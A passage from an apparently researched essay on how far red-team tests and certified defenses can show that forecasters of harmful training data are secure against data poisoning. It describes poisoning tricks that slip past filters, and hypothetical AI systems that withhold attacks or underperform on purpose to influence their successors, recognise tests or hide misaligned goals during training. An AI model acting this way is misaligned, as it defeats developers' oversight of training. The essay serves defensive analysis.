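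| Looser claim | Why the test doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| No such dataset exists | The team tried a tiny share of the possible datasets |
| Nobody could find one | Someone else may have better ideas, more knowledge or a larger budget |
| The forecaster is accurate | A forecaster that flags every dataset would also pass |
| Any dataset with a low forecast is safe | The forecaster may still miss accidents that no attacker would think of |
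| The forecaster will work for the next model | Another model may react badly to data that left this one unchanged |
| The forecaster will still be secure next year | Attackers improve, and the forecaster itself may change |

The absence of known successful attacks doesn't establish the first of these claims, because the number of known cases depends on how hard people have looked. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find thousands of datasets with surprising side effects, where earlier projects had found only dozens. They concluded that the earlier examples came from a large and mostly unexplored region of possible data, although the small number might have suggested that such datasets were rare.

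A forecaster can also change without its designers doing anything. Chen and colleagues' decomposed forecaster uses GPT-5, a commercial language model, to inspect the data. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update such models silently, so researchers can't be sure which version they tested. If GPT-5 changes, an earlier pass applies to a forecaster no longer in use. A developer should at least rerun the red team's best attempts after every known update.

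### Why random samples do not settle it

Statistics can put a limit on a miss rate without any attacker. If a forecaster misses a share *m* of harmful datasets, the chance that it catches all of *n* harmful datasets chosen at random is:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *n* = 60 and *m* = 4.9%, this chance is 5%. So if a forecaster catches all 60 harmful datasets, the developer can be 95% confident that the forecaster's miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 harmful datasets without a miss.

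All 60 datasets have to be harmful, because a forecaster can only miss a harmful one. If 22% of ordinary datasets increase the behavior, the developer would have to train on about 270 to find 60 harmful ones. A random sample of 60 would contain only about 13, and catching all 13 would show only that the miss rate is at most about 21%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to data drawn the same way as the sample. Suppose a forecaster catches every harmful dataset except those of one unusual kind, which make up one in 10,000. A random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including one. The forecaster's miss rate on random data is only 0.01%, but an attacker who discovers the unusual kind can make it miss every time.

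The attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* worked partly by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each one looked normal and passed the filter that measured distance to the nearest neighbors. Testing that filter on more random errors would not have exposed the problem, because random errors seldom cluster.

Good calibration on ordinary data doesn't carry over to attack data either. The decomposed forecaster of Chen and colleagues has an expected calibration error of 0.05, so its probabilities differ from the actual frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. If it gives many ordinary datasets a 10% probability, the behavior should rise in roughly 10% of them. But an attacker looks for the exceptions, so the behavior could rise in every dataset the attacker submits, even if the forecaster gives each one a 10% probability.

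A red team's failed attacks aren't a random sample of possible attacks either. Sixty flagged datasets may all be variations on one bad idea, so catching them all doesn't show that the method misses at most 5% of attacks in general.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

A pass is better understood as evidence about the forecaster, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to succeed if success was possible. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that an attacker with the stated knowledge and budget could beat the forecaster. Let *s* be the chance that this team would find a successful attack if one was within reach. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the forecaster can be beaten, given that it passed, is:

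*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose 50 of 100 forecasters can be beaten. A team that succeeds against 90% of the beatable forecasters beats 45 of them. The other 5 pass, along with the 50 that can't be beaten, so 5 of the 55 that pass, or 9%, are beatable. A team that succeeds against only 30% beats 15, so 35 of the 85 that pass, or 41%, are beatable.

The answer also depends on the starting probability, shown across the top of this table:

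| Team's chance of success | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 74% | 93% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% | 88% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 16% |

Even odds may be generous, because many published defenses failed when researchers re-tested them. Forecasters are harder to attack than those defenses, but a developer who starts out 95% sure that a forecaster is weak should still think it probably weak after it survives a team that breaks 90% of weak forecasters.

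Several mediocre teams can replace one good team only if they fail for different reasons. If the forecaster has a 50% chance of being weak, and each team would beat a weak forecaster 30% of the time, then failures by seven independent teams lower that chance to 8%. It could stay close to 41% if all seven use the same methods and overlook the same things.

### Measuring the team's skill

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *s*, and a team's confidence in itself is a poor basis for that estimate. Organizers can get a better estimate by having the team attack forecasters they know to be weak. These could be old forecasters that other people have beaten, or copies of the current one with a deliberate fault, such as an auditor that never reads the ends of long answers.

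The organizers should mix the weak forecasters with the real one, give the team the same budget for each, and not reveal which is which. Otherwise the team may search longer when it knows that an attack exists. If the real forecaster's code is public, a team with full copies could find a planted fault by comparing them with that code, so this works best with an unpublished forecaster.

Such a measurement would take a lot of compute and be imprecise. At the speed of the Qwen3-14B training runs described earlier, 500 runs against each of ten weak forecasters would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. If the team beat nine of the ten, the best estimate of *s* would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the forecaster had a 50% chance of being weak before the test, a pass would lower that chance to 9% at an *s* of 90%, but only to 31% at an *s* of 55%.

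The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the organizers can only use weaknesses that somebody has already found or invented, while a real forecaster's remaining weaknesses may be ones nobody has thought of.

Auditors of finished models already have a benchmark of models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviors. Ye and colleagues present their DSSE-1 collection as the counterpart for predictions made before training. Both can measure how good the defenders are, but nobody seems to have published a set of deliberately weak forecasters, which would measure how good the attackers are.

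### When the attacker is more capable than the team

*s* is lower if the attacker a developer worries about is better than the red team. Suppose the team would find 90% of the weaknesses that people can discover, but an advanced AI system could exploit twice as many as people can discover. The team's chance of finding a weakness that the system could use might then be only 45%. If the odds were again even before the test, a pass would leave a 35% chance that the system can beat the forecaster.

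Passing a red-team test is especially limited evidence for forecasts about an AI system that writes training data for its successor, because the system may find attacks that a weaker red team missed. The more capable the system, the weaker the evidence. A developer could add the system to the red team, which would solve the problem if the system made an honest effort. But a system that wanted to influence its successor would have a reason to withhold a good attack.

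Including deliberately weak forecasters would give some protection against an attacking system that underperforms on purpose. If a system does well on other research tasks but can't beat any of the weak forecasters, the developer should suspect that it isn't trying. If it beats the weak forecasters but not the real one, it may have tried its best, or it may have recognized the test and reported only the attacks that the organizers already knew.

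### Between the test and real use

A competent team's honest failure can still mislead a developer if the test differs from the way the developer trains and uses models.

Chen and colleagues, for example, use multiple-choice questions to decide whether a behavior emerged. They discarded any question on which one of three leading models chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, because they thought it was probably ambiguous. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it also removes situations in which good models disagree about what to do. In one sycophancy question, a user asks for approval of a plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the plan. A model that had learned to flatter people by playing down risks might never choose such an obviously sycophantic answer. The test would then classify the training data as harmless, and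 the red team would record its attack as a failure even though it had worked.

Chen and colleagues suggest basing future labels on audits of the model's conversations or on simulations of real use. Until someone does this, a red team could use open conversation to audit a sample of its attacks that appear to have failed.

Commercial datasets can also be far larger than the ones tested. Chen and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 examples, and those of Ye and colleagues mostly had about 150. Suppose 100 examples are enough to produce a behavior. An auditor who read 150 random examples from a dataset of 1,000 would almost certainly see at least one of them, but with a million examples the chance would be about 1.5%. The auditor of Chen and colleagues can also search the data, which should help, but nobody has measured how much it helps at that scale. The attack could also become harder, because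 100 examples might have less effect among a million than among 1,000.

The tests also concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate existing responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a grader rewards the better ones. Most of the text that shapes the model doesn't exist until training begins, so a forecaster would have to work from the tasks and the grader. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest forecasting from early checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A pass on fine-tuning data is very weak evidence about a forecaster for reinforcement learning, because it would use different inputs and attackers could change different things.

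The hardest difference to remove is that a test covers only behaviors that somebody has listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations before restoring it. A red team working from the old list would not have known to look for those failures. The tests of Ye and colleagues would probably have missed them too, since they cover only single exchanges.

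A forecaster might still detect that a dataset is generally harmful without predicting the specific harm. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by withholding some behaviors when fitting the forecaster, then checking whether its spillover score flags the datasets that cause those behaviors. The score measures the strongest push toward any misbehavior. This test seems worth doing, although a narrow side effect might not affect the score at all.

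### What a successful attack establishes

One verified success by the red team is enough to disprove a claim that the forecaster is secure under the stated conditions, but it does not show how often attacks work or that the forecaster is useless. The decomposed forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 on ordinary data would still be a correct measurement after a successful attack. A developer worried mainly about accidents could reasonably keep using the forecaster, but one worried about a malicious contractor could not rely on it alone.

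A successful attack can be more informative if it targets an idealized version of the forecaster. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied an "oracle" data filter that knew what the clean data looked like, which no real filter would. They reasoned that if attackers could beat even this filter, people should worry about real ones. A red team could similarly attack a version of the decomposed forecaster whose auditor reads all 1,000 examples. If the attack data fool that version, having the normal auditor read a few more examples is unlikely to help.

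### Why a repaired forecaster needs a fresh attack

Designers who learn of a successful attack will usually try to repair the forecaster, perhaps by adding the attack data to the datasets used to fit it. If the repaired forecaster then flags that same data, they have shown only that the repair works on cases they had already seen.

The red team should get the repaired forecaster, an explanation of the repair and a budget at least as large as before, and then build new data. Its old attacks are still useful as a minimum check. The designers should also measure the false alarm rate again, because the easiest repair is to make the forecaster flag more data of every kind.

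Starting from even odds again would be too optimistic, because the forecaster has already had one weakness that its designers missed, which makes others more likely. If the designers now put the chance of another weakness at 80%, a pass against a team with a 90% success rate would lower that chance to 29%.

Designers who repair a forecaster after each attack by the same team may end up with one that is good at resisting that team in particular. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, a July 2026 essay by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns about a similar process in training. Developers change the training each time they notice bad behavior, and although each change may be reasonable, together the changes amount to optimizing against the warning signs. After several rounds of repairs to a forecaster, a new team would provide better evidence, and the published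 result should include the number of rounds.

### What a proof would add

A red team can only report on the attacks it tried. Steinhardt and colleagues found a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody had thought of, though for a much simpler problem.

In their setting, a developer filters out unusual examples and trains a classifier on the rest. An attacker may add poisoned examples numbering up to *ε* times the *n* clean ones. Their upper limit on the damage is approximately:

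worst loss ≤ minimum over *θ* of [(1/*n*) *L*(*θ*; *C*) + *ε* × maximum over *z* in *F* of *ℓ*(*θ*; *z*)]

*C* is the clean data, and *L* is the model's total loss on it, where a higher loss means worse predictions. *F* is the set of examples that pass the filter, and *ℓ* is the loss on a single example *z*.

For any fixed model *θ*, the attacker does the most damage by finding the allowed example that the model handles worst and adding copies of it until the budget runs out. The expression in square brackets is the total loss in that case. Training picks the model that best fits the data it receives, so the trained model's loss on those data can't be higher than the loss of *θ*. This is true of every *θ*, so the lowest total across all models is an upper limit on the trained model's loss under every allowed attack.

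The method finds this limit by repeatedly searching for the worst allowed example and then adjusting the model to handle it better. The examples it collects also form an attack. If the damage from that attack is close to the limit, the limit is nearly exact.

Steinhardt and colleagues certified upper limits on the error rates of two classifiers, with the oracle filter and poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The limit was 7% for a classifier of handwritten digits and 10% for a classifier of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised either error rate above 4%.

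The guarantee depended heavily on the oracle. A realistic filter has to estimate what normal examples look like from data that include the poison. The same amount of poison raised the error rate on digits to 40% against such a filter. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the realistic filter when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data.

They also assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test results to be similar, and that filtering out a few clean examples does little harm. The loss must also be convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a bad solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The calculation also needs the clean data, which a developer under attack wouldn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare designs, not to guarantee that a system in use is safe.

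### From averages to single answers

Three years later, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify neural networks. They divide the training data into *k* separate parts, train one network on each part, and let the networks vote. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Apart from ties, the winning answer is safe from any attack that adds or removes at most this many examples:

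(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If the vote is 70 to 30, for instance, an attacker who adds or removes 19 examples can't change the result. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. This guarantee applies to one answer at a time, while the limit of Steinhardt and colleagues covers average performance.

The strength of the guarantee varied widely. It covered more than 500 added or removed examples for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, but only nine for small color photographs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes a different approach but acknowledges that voting methods work with larger models than its own method does.

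Language models are harder to certify because each word they produce affects the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting method to these models. They distinguish a guarantee that an attacker can't change a response at all from a guarantee that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful response.

The main experiment split 50,000 examples of models using software tools into 500 parts and trained a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool call. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without the training. But a response took 150 seconds on one GPU, up from 0.3 seconds, because 500 models had to vote. Running them in parallel would remove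 the delay but require far more hardware.

The guarantees were weaker for training on human preferences, where Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts. Against an attacker who changed nine examples, even the best method could guarantee only that about the first token of a response would stay the same. Guarantees against a particular harmful response covered more tokens, 8 or 9 on average for a single prompt and at least 21 when the calculation treated many prompts together. Voting protected better in practice than the guarantees did. When an existing attack altered 10% of the preference data, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst case for one of the models.

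### Where a pass and a proof differ

A proof covers every attacker who stays within its assumptions, however clever, so no one has to estimate a red team's skill. It also remains valid when attackers get better computers.

None of these proofs concerns a forecaster, however. They cover defenses that protect the trained model by changing how the developer trains it, and they assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can change. Such a proof would be useful against an outsider who can slip 100 examples into a set of 50,000, but not against a contractor who writes the whole dataset, since there is no clean version to compare it with. A red team can still test a forecaster against that contractor, so here a pass is better evidence than a proof, even though it's weaker in principle.

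A proof about a forecaster would have to show that no dataset with a forecast below the threshold can increase the behavior in the target model. That would require a precise definition of the behavior and a theory of what large neural networks learn from data, which nobody has. Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defenses of language models while researchers can't formally define what counts as harmful or limit what an attacker may do. It may be possible to prove narrower results, such as a limit on how far a few changed examples can move the forecast. Such a limit would protect the forecast from tampering but wouldn't show that the forecast was right.

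### Deciding whether to train

How much a developer can rely on a pass depends on what happens if the forecast is wrong. If a small fine-tuning run in a secure environment produces a bad model, the developer will probably detect and delete it. For such a run, a forecast of low risk seems a good enough reason to go ahead if the forecaster recently passed a test against a strong red team. The same evidence would not be enough for a very large run whose model might be hard to contain or might help train other models. Chen and colleagues think forecasts need more progress before developers can rely on them even for choosing ordinary training data.

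Developers already make the larger kind of decision. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were affecting how fast it developed models. The newsletter thezvi quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs helped it test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

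The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A passing result could support one step in such an argument, that a supplier with particular knowledge and resources probably couldn't have hidden a listed behavior from the forecaster. At present it could contribute very little to the decisions OpenAI describes, because the published tests don't cover reinforcement learning.

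Audits of the trained model are indispensable because they examine what the model does, whatever caused it. But OpenAI notes that people usually design evaluations around bad behaviors they already know about, and that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Another weakness is that an audit comes after the developer has created the model.

Using the forecaster and the audit together is better than using either alone, but it's easy to overestimate the benefit. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of passing the forecaster and a 20% chance of passing the audit. If the two are independent, 2% of attacks pass both, but if every attack that passes the forecaster also passes the audit, 10% do. An attacker who knows about both checks will look for data that pass both, so a red team should sometimes attack the two together.

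Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the resulting model. These assessments would include testing checkpoints, inspecting training data and graders, and reviewing the developer's decisions during the run. Its main argument is that a model might reveal misaligned goals partway through training but learn to conceal them by the end. Apollo Research considers this likely, though it is very uncertain. It isn't neutral about the need for such assessments, since it plans to sell or otherwise provide them, but its argument doesn't depend on who carries them out.

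Outside reviewers would need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and the science of detecting hidden goals during training is immature. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Reviewers could also send the developer a set of grading prompts and get back only the scores. They could send a forecaster in the same way. If they kept its verdicts from whoever prepared the data, nobody could revise the data to suit the forecaster.

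Outsiders can also make a passing result more believable. If a developer hires its own red team, chooses the budget and reports the outcome, the public has to trust the developer at every step. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, where higher levels justify more confidence in the findings. A red team's report could carry a similar grade, based on who chose the team and how much the team could see.

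Reviews of the developer's decisions may be the most useful addition to a forecast, because they can show how a dataset passed the test. A dataset that passed on its first submission can have the same low forecast as one that passed after 20 revisions, but the revised dataset deserves much less trust. If the developer keeps a record of every submission, both the developer and any outside reviewer who sees the record can tell the two apart.
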